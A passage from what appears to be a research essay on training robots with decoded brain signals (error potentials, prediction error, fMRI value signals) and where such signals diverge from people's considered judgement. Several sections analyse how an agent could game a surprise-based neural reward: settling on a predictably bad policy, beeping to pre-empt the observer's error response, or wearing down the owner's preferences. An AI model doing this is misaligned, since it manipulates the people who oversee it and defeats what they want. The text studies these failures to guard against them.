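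*An MEG signature corresponding to an axiomatic model of reward prediction error* reports a magnetic brain signal that did better. It appeared over the front and centre of the head about 320 milliseconds after wins and losses, and it passed all three tests reasonably well. In the last test, it did not differ between certain wins and certain losses, which counts against the preference reading, at least for this signal. However, failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than finding one, and the researchers had searched the recordings for a signal that fitted the theory.

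#### Why the data need assumptions about the person

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a more general result about inferring what people want from what they do. It describes a person as a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's mistakes and biases.

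Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner, meaning the process that turns preferences into actions. Someone who always chooses tea might like tea and choose well, dislike tea and choose as badly as possible, or have no preference and choose tea by reflex. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that picking the simplest explanation doesn't help, because crude explanations like these are among the simplest. They also argue that reversing both the reward function and the planner in a sensible explanation gives one that is about as simple but has the opposite preferences. An observer therefore needs assumptions about the person that behaviour alone cannot supply.

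Their proof concerns behaviour, but a similar problem arises with brain responses. For any signal and any value of r, some expectation satisfies the formula. The owner's signal of −0.11 fits someone who hates the high shelf (r = −1) and expected −0.89, but it also fits someone who loves it (r = 1) and expected 1.11.

Expectations are easier to investigate than planners, because researchers can ask people what they expect and compare the answers with what those people have seen. But this assumes that people can report their expectations, and that the brain response depends on the expectations they report. An engineer might also assume that preferences change more slowly than expectations, so a signal that faded within a week would indicate a change in expectations. This assumption is often sensible, but it would give the wrong answer for an owner whose preferences changed overnight because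 her toddler had started climbing.

### Training while expectations stay fixed

An agent can find a good policy, or rule for choosing actions, without knowing what every outcome is worth. A signed signal can be enough for that, even when nobody has measured V.

Most tasks have several steps, so the formula needs to include the future:

**signal = r + γV(next state) − V(state)**

A state is the situation at a given moment. The discount γ is a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The formula for the arm approaching the wine glass is the special case where r is 0 and γ is 1.

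Suppose an agent adds up the signals over a whole task, discounting later signals in the same way as later rewards. Every expectation between the start and the end appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. If nothing remains to be expected at the end, the result is:

**total signal = total reward − V(start)**

The table works through one trip to the kitchen cupboard, with γ set to 1.

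| | High shelf | Low shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's expectation at the start | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Her expectation once the robot turns towards the shelf | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| Signal when the robot turns | −0.7 | 0.1 |
| Reward when the cup lands | −1 | 0 |
| Signal when the cup lands | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total signal | −0.8 | 0.2 |

The totals differ by 1, as the rewards do. The owner's starting expectation shifts both totals by the same amount, so the best policy is the same as if the robot received the rewards directly. Her expectations don't have to be accurate, as long as her expectation for each state doesn't change.

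Ng, Harada and Russell proved the general result in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Engineers often add rewards to help an agent learn faster, a practice called reward shaping. Ng and colleagues showed that the best policy stays the same if the added reward is the difference between the values that a function, called a potential, assigns to successive states. In the signal, V is the potential. They also proved that no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

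*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines what different kinds of data can reveal about a reward function. Several models of expert behaviour determine the reward only up to potential shaping and one further change that leaves average rewards unchanged. The paper points out that this ambiguity need not matter if every remaining candidate leads to the same policy. An unknown but fixed V is harmless in the same way.

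#### When the cancellation fails

The cancellation works only if the decoder detects good surprises as well as bad ones. Suppose the robot turns towards the high shelf to get around its owner, then puts the cup on the low shelf. The full signal is −0.7 at the turn and 0.9 when the robot puts the cup down, which adds up to 0.2, the same as for the direct route. If the decoder detects only bad surprises, the detour scores −0.7, almost as bad as the −0.8 for putting the cup on the high shelf.

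*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (Xu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) includes a method in which the program subtracts a penalty whenever it detects an error-related potential (ErrP) but adds nothing for a pleasant surprise. Rewarding progress without penalizing setbacks can also be a mistake. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a presentation of Ng and colleagues' work, describes an agent that went in circles because it was rewarded for approaching its goal but not penalized for moving away.

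If the observer always expected the best possible behaviour, a decoder that detects only bad surprises would miss nothing, because no action could be better than expected, leaving luck aside. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) analyse the optimal advantage, which has this property because it measures how far an action falls short of the best one available. The best action scores 0 and any worse action scores below 0.

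Knox and colleagues studied how a program learns a reward from people's choices between short clips of an agent's behaviour. If people judge the clips by how far each decision fell short of the best one, the program will mistakenly learn the optimal advantage, which measures that shortfall, instead of the reward. The exact optimal advantage does no harm when used as a reward, because it equals the true reward plus potential shaping, but a learned version contains errors, and even a small constant error can matter. If returning to an earlier state gives the agent a net gain, it can repeat the loop and never finish the task. If every loop gives a net loss, the agent will finish as soon as it can, even when it would do better to continue.

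They tested this in 90 small simulated worlds by comparing two agents. One treated the learned advantage as a reward, and the other simply chose the action with the highest advantage. The two performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, the gain or loss from the best loop correctly predicted which agent did better.

The same problem could affect a neural reward of 1 − p, where p is the decoder's probability of an error. If p is 0.2 for an ordinary movement, each step earns 0.8. A robot that finishes in ten steps earns 8, while one that wanders harmlessly for a hundred steps earns 80. With a reward of −p, each step earns −0.2, so the robot gets a higher total by finishing sooner. Each attempt in Kim and colleagues' pick-and-place study lasted 1,000 steps, so adding a constant to the reward would have changed every attempt's total by the same amount. For a household robot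 with no fixed time limit, the constant could change which behavior earns the most.

### Training when expectations catch up

A person's expectations could plausibly stay fixed while they watch a set of recordings in one sitting, but a person who lives with a robot will learn what it does.

Return to the update rule in which each exposure closes 20% of the gap between expectation and outcome. Each change in V is then 0.2 times the signal. Adding up all the signals gives:

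**total signal = 5 × (final V − initial V)**

Suppose the owner starts by expecting 0. A robot that always produces an outcome worth 1 eventually raises her expectation to almost 1, so its total signal approaches 5, however many years it works. A robot that behaves badly for a year and then reforms also raises her expectation to almost 1, so it collects the same total. The bad year doesn't lower the total because the pleasant surprises after the reform offset the disappointments before it.

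The average signal therefore approaches zero for every steady policy, good or bad. After a few months, an owner would have nothing left to learn about a robot that is always helpful or one that is always a nuisance, so the two robots' average signals would not differ.

#### Feedback that depends on what the agent usually does

People's deliberate feedback also depends on an agent's past behaviour. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green squares. Participants rated each step from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). The dog took the same route on its first two walks, which was either bad (straight through the green squares), alright (a slow detour) or good (the shortest permitted path). On its third walk, it took the slow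 detour in every case.

| Earlier behaviour | Average rating of the first step of the detour |
|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

People used to a badly behaved dog praised the same step that others punished. MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback as an advantage, meaning how much better or worse an action is than the agent's current policy. As the agent adopts an action, that action's advantage falls to zero.

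The ratings don't completely fit this model. A dog that had always taken the detour was doing nothing new, so its advantage was zero, yet people rated the step at −18.3. They apparently compared the dog with a standard as well as with its past. If brain responses are prediction errors, they should not reflect the comparison with a standard, so a deliberate rating would contain information about a familiar fault that the brain response would not.

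#### Learning from a signal that averages zero

The robot can still learn from a signal that averages zero. If the owner has come to expect −1 and the robot does something worth 1, the signal is 2. The robot can learn from this to choose that action more often, even though the signal will fade once the owner comes to expect the action.

MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning method called COACH around this idea. Positive feedback makes an action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely, but COACH doesn't store the feedback as the action's permanent value. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a version of the method converges under advantage feedback, although the average advantage under the agent's own policy is always zero. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), a survey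 of learning from brain signals, describes how COACH uses human feedback in place of the error that the program would otherwise calculate.

MacGlashan and colleagues also showed how a program can fail when it treats fading feedback as a fixed value. They used an older method, TAMER, to train a small wheeled robot to stay still near a ball and move forward near a cylinder, and the trainer rewarded staying with a rapid burst of positive signals. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed, and the trainer gave it a single reward. Because this reward was weaker than the earlier burst, TAMER lowered its estimate of the value of staying, and the robot drove forward. With COACH, any reward for staying would have made the robot more likely to stay.

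A brain response that weakened with familiarity could cause the same failure. The risk is greater for programs that store and reuse old rewards, as the one in Kim and colleagues' study does. With a live observer, such a program would store different rewards for the same movement, depending on what the observer expected at the time.

### How a reliably bad policy can win

If the response is unsigned, an agent could learn the wrong behaviour rather than simply fail to learn. This could happen, for example, if a program penalises surprise and the observer has had time to learn each policy.

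| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 1 on 80% of trials, −1 on 20% | Always 1 | Always −1 |
| Average outcome, which the observer comes to expect | 0.6 | 1 | −1 |
| Average surprise | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| Average bad surprise only | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |

Under policy A, a good outcome differs from the expectation by 0.4 and a bad one by 1.6, so the average surprise is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.64. Policy C's outcomes are all bad, but they are always expected, so it receives no penalty. It therefore scores better than policy A and the same as policy B, whose outcomes are all good.

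The policies rank in the same order if the decoder detects only outcomes that are worse than expected. Policy A still leads to disappointment on a fifth of trials, with an average penalty of 0.32, while policy C never does. Policy A also still ranks below policy C when the decoder is imperfect. If it detects 80% of disappointments and raises a false alarm on 10% of other trials, it reports errors on 24% of trials under policy A and 10% under policy C.

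The bad policy scores better only after repeated trials. Suppose the observer starts by expecting 0 and each trial closes 20% of the gap between expectation and outcome. Policy C is very disappointing at first, but if the program counts only bad surprises, policy C's total penalty falls below policy A's expected total after 18 trials. If each trial closes only 5% of the gap, this takes 68 trials. A program that compared the policies after ten trials would choose correctly, so a brief laboratory test could easily miss the problem.

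#### Comparing actions instead of policies

The result also depends on how the program learns. The table above compares policies after the observer has adjusted to each, but many programs compare individual actions while the observer's expectation is roughly constant. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another is worth −1, and the observer knows how often the robot chooses each.

| What the program receives | Robot usually bad (10% good actions): good action, bad action | Robot usually good (80% good actions): good action, bad action |
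|---|---|---|
| Signed signal | 1.8, −0.2 | 0.4, −1.6 |
| Penalty for bad surprises only | 0, −0.2 | 0, −1.6 |
| Penalty for all surprises | −1.8, −0.2 | −0.4, −1.6 |

The signed signal favours the good action by a margin of 2 in both cases. A penalty for bad surprises also favours the good action, but the margin shrinks to 0.2 when the robot is usually bad, and a decoder with its boundary at −0.3 would not detect that difference.

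Penalising every surprise favours whichever action is already common. Training therefore improves a robot that behaves well more than half the time and worsens one that behaves well less than half the time, as most robots do when training begins. Even with the neural reward, Kim and colleagues' robot arm succeeded in only 2% of attempts early in training and 17% midway through. If a live observer's brain had responded only to how surprising each result was, successes would have been penalised more than failures.

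### Surprise minimisation and the dark room

Some researchers deliberately train agents to avoid surprise. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) rewarded agents for reaching situations similar to those they had already experienced. The agents learned to play the video games Tetris and Doom, to keep a simulated humanoid from falling and to escape enemies in a maze, all without a reward for the task itself.

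Training agents to minimise surprise worked because the environments were unstable. If a Tetris player does nothing, the pile of blocks keeps changing until the game ends, so keeping things predictable takes skill. A household where cups always go on the high shelf is already stable, so avoiding surprise gives a robot no reason to improve it. The agents also minimised their own surprise rather than a person's.

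A creature that wanted only to avoid surprise could find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Critics of surprise minimisation as a theory of behaviour call this the dark-room problem. Defenders usually reply that some expectations never adjust. A creature built to expect food will keep finding hunger surprising, so it will leave the room.

The same reply could apply to the robot's owner if part of her expectation stays fixed, perhaps because she never fully accepts that a cup belongs out of reach. Suppose expectations start at 0 and move only a fraction f of the way to the true average. If the agent is penalized for bad surprises, the penalty per trial is 1 − f under policy C and 0.2 + 0.12f under policy A, so policy C does better only if f is greater than about 0.71. The cursor experiment by Zander and colleagues gives some reason for optimism, because people still responded to moves away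 from the target after hundreds of random jumps. But this is a weak test, because random jumps didn't teach people to expect the wrong move.

### Changing the person instead of the behaviour

A robot could also reduce its penalties by changing what a person expects before the decoder measures their response. If it beeps before misplacing each cup, the owner's expectation drops from 0 to −1 at the beep, and the cup's arrival on the high shelf produces no further signal. The total signal is still −1, but a decoder that uses only the half second after the cup lands would detect no error.

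A robot could learn to beep without being programmed to, if it made various noises while learning and one of them was followed by fewer penalties, much as Ehrlich and Cheng's robot learned to nod. The obvious precaution is to record the response from the moment the person can tell what is coming.

More troublingly, the robot could change what its owner wants. If she came to like the high shelf, the penalties would stop. That might be harmless if she changed her mind for good reasons, but the decoder's output would be the same if the robot had worn her down.

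In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an agent may be manipulating or overriding people's preferences when it pushes them into situations where their behaviour serves their own reward function very badly. To apply this test, an engineer would need to know that reward function, which they prove cannot be inferred from behaviour alone.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether they could get people to state preferences in a way that better fits the model a learning program uses. They wanted to help the program learn what people really want. In these studies, designers chose to influence people, so the work doesn't show that a robot would learn to shift preferences by itself.

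### Adding a task reward

An engineer can reply that nobody needs to train a robot on brain responses alone. As in Kim and colleagues' experiments, the program can add them to a task reward with a weight α:

**total reward = task reward + α × neural reward**

Suppose the task reward equals the true value of each outcome and the neural reward, weighted by α, penalizes surprise. Policy A scores 0.6 − 0.64α and policy C scores −1, so policy C scores higher only if α exceeds 2.5. If the decoder detects only bad surprises, α must exceed 5. A modest weight is therefore safe when the task reward already captures what the person wants.

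But engineers turn to brain responses because the task reward is incomplete. If the kitchen robot earns the same task reward for either shelf, its choice depends only on the brain response. Any penalty for surprise will then make it favour the shelf that the owner finds more predictable.

Predictability has value around machines, because someone who knows where a heavy arm will move can keep out of its way. If each unit of surprise reduces the value she gets by α units, the calculation above describes her actual preferences, and she would be right to choose policy C when α is above 2.5. An α that high is conceivable for an industrial arm that could injure her, but much less so for a robot putting away cups. The engineer needs to find out how much she values predictability, and the brain response doesn't show this.

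A small reward for predictability can also help with other tasks. Berseth and colleagues found that adding their reward for low surprise to a task reward sped up learning. In *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021), a simulated energy-management system worked best with a weight of about 0.12 on surprise, and energy use became steadier. Both studies measured the agent's surprise, so they offer only indirect support for penalising a person's surprise.

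#### The 2025 results on weighting

The most detailed results for a neural reward come from Kim and colleagues' study of a simulated arm avoiding obstacles.

| Weight on the neural reward | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.86 |

Success rates varied greatly between runs, with standard deviations of 32 to 45 percentage points, so the small differences between weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 mean little. The drop at 0.5 is larger. Kim and colleagues suggest that a high weight amplifies the noise in the brain signal and makes the arm too cautious to finish the task.

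*Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025), a master's thesis based on the pick-and-place experiment, again reports the best results at a weight of 0.7. This doesn't necessarily contradict the obstacle study, because the two experiments calculated the neural reward differently and trained the arm for different lengths of time. But it means engineers can't reuse a good weight from one robot on another.

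Researchers also disagree about how the weight should change during training. Kim suggests starting low, so that the robot explores, and raising the weight later to emphasise human preferences. Xu and colleagues do the opposite in their main method, where the weight starts at 3, falls to about 1.1 after 80 rounds of training and is below 0.1 after 300. They chose this schedule to limit the damage from wrongly decoded responses. Lowering the weight would also be safer with a live observer, because her later responses would depend more on what she had learned to expect from the robot.

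### Evidence from agents trained on brain signals

The overcautious arm with a weight of 0.5 looks a little like policy C, but observers' changing expectations cannot explain its behaviour, because the program used old EEG recordings and nobody watched the arm. Kim and colleagues don't explain how the program matched each recording to what the arm had just done. If the match was poor, the neural reward would have contained little information about the arm's behaviour.

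Xu and colleagues used new recordings from five people who watched agents play three simple computer games. In their main method, the observers watched sample games before training began. The program learned a reward from their decoded responses, then used it to train the agent. Learning was 2.25 times as fast, and the method needed about 76% fewer responses than collecting one at every step. The observers had finished watching before the agent was trained, so they couldn't adapt to it, and this design comes close to fixed expectations. In the simpler version, people gave feedback throughout training, so their expectations could have changed. But the games had obvious goals, and the researchers were interested in how quickly the agents reached them.

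Live brain responses have made an agent more predictable in at least one experiment, Ehrlich and Cheng's guessing game. But the robot's purpose in that game was to be easy to read, so becoming more predictable also made it better at its task. In Zander and colleagues' experiment, a cursor that moved steadily towards its target was likewise both predictable and good at its task.

None of these experiments tested whether an agent would become predictable at the expense of what people want. A simple gambling game could test this. In each block of 40 rounds, the agent would choose either a gamble that wins the observer a point 80% of the time and loses her one otherwise, or a certain loss of one point. The program would score each choice by the number of errors it decoded per round, and observers would report what they expected and which option they wanted. If the agent settled on the certain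 loss while observers still said they wanted the gamble, it would have learned to be predictable at their expense.

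## Where brain responses and considered judgement disagree

If the agent in that gambling game settled on the certain loss while observers still asked for the gamble, an engineer would have to choose between the observers' brain responses and their answers. Experiments have already produced such conflicts. In some cases the brain responds to a difference that people don't report, and in others people judge something to be wrong but their brains don't produce the expected response.

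### Errors that people do not report

Nieuwenhuis, Ridderinkhof and colleagues (2001), in *Error-related brain potentials are differentially related to awareness of response errors*, asked 15 students to look away from a spot of light that flashed on a screen. A sudden flash attracts the eyes automatically, so the students often glanced at it before correcting themselves. After each trial, they pressed a key if they thought they had glanced at the flash. They looked the wrong way in about 19% of trials and failed to report roughly 60% of these errors.

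Two brain responses followed the errors. The error negativity, a dip in voltage about 80 milliseconds after the eyes began to move, did not differ reliably between reported and unreported errors (p = 0.28). The error positivity, a slower rise between 200 and 400 milliseconds, was much larger after reported errors. The students became more careful only after errors they reported, taking 349 milliseconds to start their next correct eye movement, compared with 321 after unreported errors and 323 overall.

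On this evidence, a brain response could alert a machine to mistakes that nobody had noticed. But later work has made the finding less certain. *Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?* (Shalgi and Deouell, 2013) lists eleven studies that replicated it and six that found a larger negativity after errors people noticed. According to *Error awareness and the insula*, one study that found such a difference used the same kind of eye-movement task.

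Shalgi and Deouell's explanation is that people notice some of the errors they don't report. People report an error only when they are sure enough, and some want to be surer than others. Suppose the negativity measures 4 microvolts after an error that someone suspects and zero after one she misses completely. If she suspected half of the errors she didn't report, the average for unreported errors is 2 microvolts, even though the errors she missed produced no negativity.

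People judged whether each of their responses was correct, then bet money on that judgement. When they made an error but bet heavily that they had been right, the early negativity in their brain response was no larger than after correct responses they were sure of. When they bet little, it was intermediate in size, whether or not they had made an error. The negativity therefore seems to follow how strongly people suspect an error, including suspicions too weak to report.

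This matters for neural rewards because people have reasons for keeping quiet. Someone who half-notices that a robot has put a spoon in the wrong drawer may say nothing because she doesn't care. A program that penalised the robot anyway would override her decision about what is worth mentioning. The comparison with robots is also indirect, because all these errors were the person's own. A person's brain can compare the movement it commanded with the correct one, but it has no record of commands for a robot's movements.

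### Real and synthetic faces

Studies of computer-generated faces also seem to show brain responses outperforming people's answers. In *Are you for real?* (Moshel, Robinson and colleagues, 2022), 22 people watched a rapid stream of images that included real and synthetic faces, and only had to press a button when a small circle in the middle of the screen turned red. Classifiers could still use their EEG to distinguish real faces from synthetic ones at better than chance. Another 200 people judged online whether faces were real. Those who saw the most realistic synthetic faces performed near chance as a group, and tended to call real faces fake and fake ones real.

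The comparison between the EEG classifiers and the online judges was uneven, however. The researchers trained the classifiers on labelled examples but gave the judges no information about how to spot a fake. Each judge saw each face once, for a fifth of a second, while the EEG participants saw it 20 times at each of two speeds. Because the judges and the EEG participants were different people, the study cannot show that anyone's brain response disagreed with that person's own answer. The University of Sydney's *Your brain is better at busting deepfakes than you* (2022) includes the researchers' warning that the finding may never lead to a foolproof detector.

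Answers that are worse than chance can also contain information. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, people correctly identified 62% of real photographs but only 20% of synthetic ones, so they called real faces synthetic almost twice as often (38%) as they did synthetic faces. They were responding to some difference between the pictures but attaching the wrong labels to it. Reversing every answer would have raised their accuracy from 41% to 59%. A trained classifier doesn't make this mistake, because researchers supply the correct labels during training.

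People can sometimes tell real faces from synthetic ones. Participants in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* called real faces real significantly more often than they did synthetic ones. The synthetic faces came from a diffusion model, a newer type of image generator than the one Moshel and colleagues used.

Even a reliable brain response to synthetic faces would not show that people object to them. Proverbio and Dosaikina (2026), in *Neural signatures of hyper-realistic AI-generated faces*, recorded EEG from people watching for faces with a bluish tint. Several waves, including the P300, were larger for synthetic faces than for real ones. Separate groups who had already judged the same pictures identified only 33% of the synthetic faces as artificial. They rated the synthetic faces as more familiar than the real ones and more attractive, with an average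 attractiveness of 3.12 out of 5 compared with 2.31. Proverbio and Dosaikina link the brain responses to this familiarity and appeal. An image generator trained to avoid the response, on the assumption that it signals disapproval, could learn to make faces that people like less.

A brain response can also change while judgement stays the same. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) briefly trained listeners on real and synthetic voices. Their EEG responses to the synthetic speech changed, but the listeners became no better at identifying it.

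### Judgements that people make up afterwards

People's own accounts are not always right either. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked them to choose the more attractive face. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the 15 trials, he used a conjuring trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead.

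Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps. In the other cases, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by mentioning a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers called this choice blindness. In a 2014 follow-up, Johansson and colleagues found that people who had accepted a swapped photograph were more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected when they saw the pair again, apparently because their false explanation had changed their preference.

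Choice blindness casts doubt on the reasons people give more than on their choices. Nothing in the experiment suggests that participants' first choice of face was insincere. Many of the preferences were probably weak too, since the photographs showed strangers the participants would never meet. An endorsed evaluation should be harder to change because it follows reflection, which this task did little to encourage. Some participants had only two or five seconds to look at each pair, and although others had unlimited time, nothing important depended on their choice.

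Recording EEG during the swap would be useful. A response in people who did not report the swap would show that their brains had registered the wrong photograph, and a decoder could use that response to recover the original choice. But these people expected to receive the photograph they had pointed to, so the response might reflect only surprise and would not show that they still preferred the face they had originally chosen.

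### Judging something wrong without the early response

People can also recognise an error without producing an error negativity. *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity* (Dumsky, Maier and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants saw a row of seven letters and pressed the key assigned to the middle one. The six letters around it were always assigned to a different key. On a third of the trials, a mask hid the middle letter completely, so participants could not know the right answer. But the experimenters had explained that pressing the key for the surrounding letters was always an error.

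The main analysis covers the 21 of 33 participants who could detect their errors well enough when the middle letter was not visible. They reported 81.6% of these errors, about the same as when the letter was visible. The researchers found no error negativity after the reported errors (p = 0.75), although the later error positivity was as large as usual.

That result depends partly on the comparison. Nobody could respond correctly on purpose when the letter was hidden, so the researchers used correct responses from trials in which it had been visible for 133 milliseconds for comparison. When they used 250-millisecond trials instead, the responses to errors were significantly more negative (p = 0.011). Dumsky and colleagues attribute this to a difference between the two sets of correct trials, which is plausible but makes the evidence less clear.

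The early brain response may require an idea of what should have happened, while judgement requires only a rule. Someone watching a robot may know that it should not open her lodger's letters but have no particular idea of what it should do instead. If so, a decoder that used only the early response might miss her objection, but one that also used the later positivity might detect it.

Other judgements might not affect either wave. Suppose the kitchen robot puts raw chicken on the shelf above the salad. Its owner watches, sees nothing odd and falls ill two days later. Her brain may respond strongly to the stomach ache, or to the news of what caused it. But a program that matches each response to the robot's latest movement would penalise whatever the robot had just done.

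A wrong that someone fully expects should produce almost no prediction error. But a tenant who is certain that her landlord will unfairly keep her deposit doesn't blame him any less when a letter confirms it. Her certainty may even be part of her complaint, since it comes from how he has treated other tenants.

People may need time to work out whether something is fair. Suppose the robot gives its owner a larger dinner than her lodger. She gets more than she expected, so a signed prediction error would be positive. Later she remembers that the lodger pays for half the food, and concludes that the robot should have divided it equally. Brain responses can reflect obvious unfairness. In a bargaining study by Boksem and De Cremer (2010), unfair offers produced a larger negative wave than fair ones, especially in people who cared strongly about fairness. Unlike the owner, those participants could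 see immediately how unfair an offer was, and the unfair offers put them at a disadvantage.

Rights are even harder to fit into the one-step formula, because r measures how good an outcome is for the observer. If the robot opens the lodger's letters and sorts them perfectly, the outcome may be good for everyone, but the owner can still judge that the robot had no right to open them.

### Truth and values in sentences

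Changing one word can make a sentence false or offensive, so sentences are a good way to test whether a fast brain response can reflect a considered judgement. The relevant response is the N400, a negative wave about 400 milliseconds after a word, which is larger when the word is unexpected or hard to fit into its context.

Fischler, Bloom and colleagues (1983), in *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification*, compared simple statements with and without the word "not". The table uses similar sentences to show the pattern they found.

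| Sentence | True? | Is the last word related to "robin"? | N400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robin is a bird | Yes | Yes | Smaller |
| A robin is a vehicle | No | No | Larger |
| A robin is not a bird | No | Yes | Smaller |
| A robin is not a vehicle | Yes | No | Larger |

The wave followed the association between the words, not the truth of the sentence. A decoder trained on the first two rows would have seemed to detect falsehood, but it would have been wrong every time on the last two. The readers knew which sentences were true, so their judgement and this brain response disagreed whenever the sentence contained "not".

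Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008), in *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle*, suspected that unnatural sentences caused the disagreement. People rarely have a reason to say that a robin is not a vehicle. They normally use "not" to reject something a listener might believe, as in "In moderation, drinking red wine isn't bad". In such natural sentences, the N400 was larger for a word that made the statement false ("good") than for one that made it true ("bad"). In unnatural negations, such as statements that a baby rabbit's fur isn't hard or isn't soft, the response was similar whether the word made the statement true or false.

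So the N400 can be sensitive to truth, but probably through expectation. The words "in moderation" lead a reader to predict a reassuring statement about wine, and "bad" completes it. Nothing in the sentence about the rabbit leads her to predict "hard", even though that word would make the sentence true. Her knowledge affects the response when it has already shaped her prediction. Kolkhorst and colleagues' method for learning path preferences benefits from this, because participants compared the paths before reading a sentence about them.

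#### Statements that offend some readers

In *Right or Wrong?*, Van Berkum, Holleman and colleagues (2009) asked whether a reader's moral values can have a similar effect. They recorded EEG while strict Christians and non-Christians completed a survey about issues such as drugs and medical ethics. A statement might begin "I think euthanasia is" and continue with either "acceptable" or "unacceptable". Each word agreed with one group's values and clashed with the other's.

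The brain response to a clash with the reader's values began within 200 to 250 milliseconds of the critical word. Strong disagreement also affected the N400. The two groups read the same statements, so the words' appearance and ordinary associations cannot explain why the responses depended on the reader's values. This makes the study better evidence for a response to personal values than the cursor experiments, in which the experimenters chose the goal.

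Expectation could still explain much of the effect. Someone who reads "I think euthanasia is" may predict the word she would use, or the one her friends usually use. Researchers could test that explanation by attributing each statement to a speaker whose opinions the reader knows. If a Christian reader knows that the speaker supports euthanasia, she should expect "acceptable" and still disagree with it. A larger response to "acceptable" than to "unacceptable" would then suggest that disagreement itself contributes to the response.

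The participants had probably held their views on these subjects for years. Their responses suggest that a considered judgement, once settled, can become fast enough to influence an involuntary response. This is encouraging for engineers who want to detect firm convictions, but less so for those whose robots present people with choices they have never thought about.

### Brain signals that follow value

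The error-related potential may be the wrong signal for detecting preferences. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. It is slower than EEG but much better at locating the activity.

Litt, Plassmann and colleagues (2011), in *Dissociating Valuation and Saliency Signals during Decision-Making*, scanned 20 people while they decided whether to eat each of 60 foods after the experiment. Half were foods most people like, such as crisps and chocolate bars, and half were foods most people dislike, such as liverwurst and baby food. At the end, the experimenters enforced one randomly chosen decision, so participants had a reason to answer honestly. Each of the four possible answers had a value and a salience.

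| Answer | Value | Salience |
|---|---|---|
| Strong no | −2 | 2 |
| No | −1 | 1 |
| Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Strong yes | 2 | 2 |

Without the disliked foods, this design could not separate value from salience, because the two are identical for the appealing foods in the last two rows. They differ in the first two rows, so a region that follows value should be least active for a strong no, while one that follows salience should be as active for a strong no as for a strong yes.

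Activity followed value but not salience in the medial orbitofrontal cortex (just above the eyes), the rostral (front) part of the anterior cingulate cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex. It followed salience but not value in the dorsal (upper) part of the anterior cingulate, the insula and some areas involved in movement. It followed both in the ventral striatum, a deep region that receives dopamine signals.

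The division within the anterior cingulate is a difficulty for engineers who use error responses. Shalgi and Deouell report that most research places the source of the error negativity in the dorsal part, where activity followed salience in the food experiment. Error responses may still carry information about value, because Litt and colleagues studied decisions about food, not reactions to mistakes, and defined salience as strength of feeling rather than surprise. EEG also can't locate activity precisely enough to match it confidently with a small region in a scan. But the result suggests that engineers who want to measure value should look at other parts of the brain.

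#### Predicting choices from people who are not choosing

Participants in the food experiment made a decision about every picture, so the scans might have recorded the process of choosing. In *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences without Choices*, Smith, Bernheim, Camerer and Rangel (2014) scanned people who were only looking at pictures of snacks, and afterwards had them make real choices between the snacks. A statistical model relating the scans to the choices could then predict choices that weren't used to build it.

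The model worked for new snacks and new groups of people, accurately enough to show that the approach was feasible. This is some of the best evidence that passive brain activity contains information about preferences. The participants were not waiting to see whether a machine would succeed, so there was no error to respond to. A picture of a favourite snack can also appeal without being surprising.

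An fMRI scanner weighs several tonnes, and the blood response it measures arrives seconds after the event, so the method is impractical for supervising a kitchen robot. The model also learned to predict choices, and people often choose snacks they later regret. It might predict that a dieter will take the chocolate bar without revealing that she would rather not want it.

### The same system trained on ratings and on brain signals

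Few studies have trained the same learning system on both people's ratings and their brain responses. *Neuroadaptive haptics* (Gehrke, Koselevs and colleagues, 2025) did so in virtual reality. Participants wore a glove that could vibrate, and they picked up and moved a virtual object. The object changed colour when they grasped it, either with no other feedback or with a sound, a vibration or both. The learning system had to find the best of these four kinds of feedback for each person.

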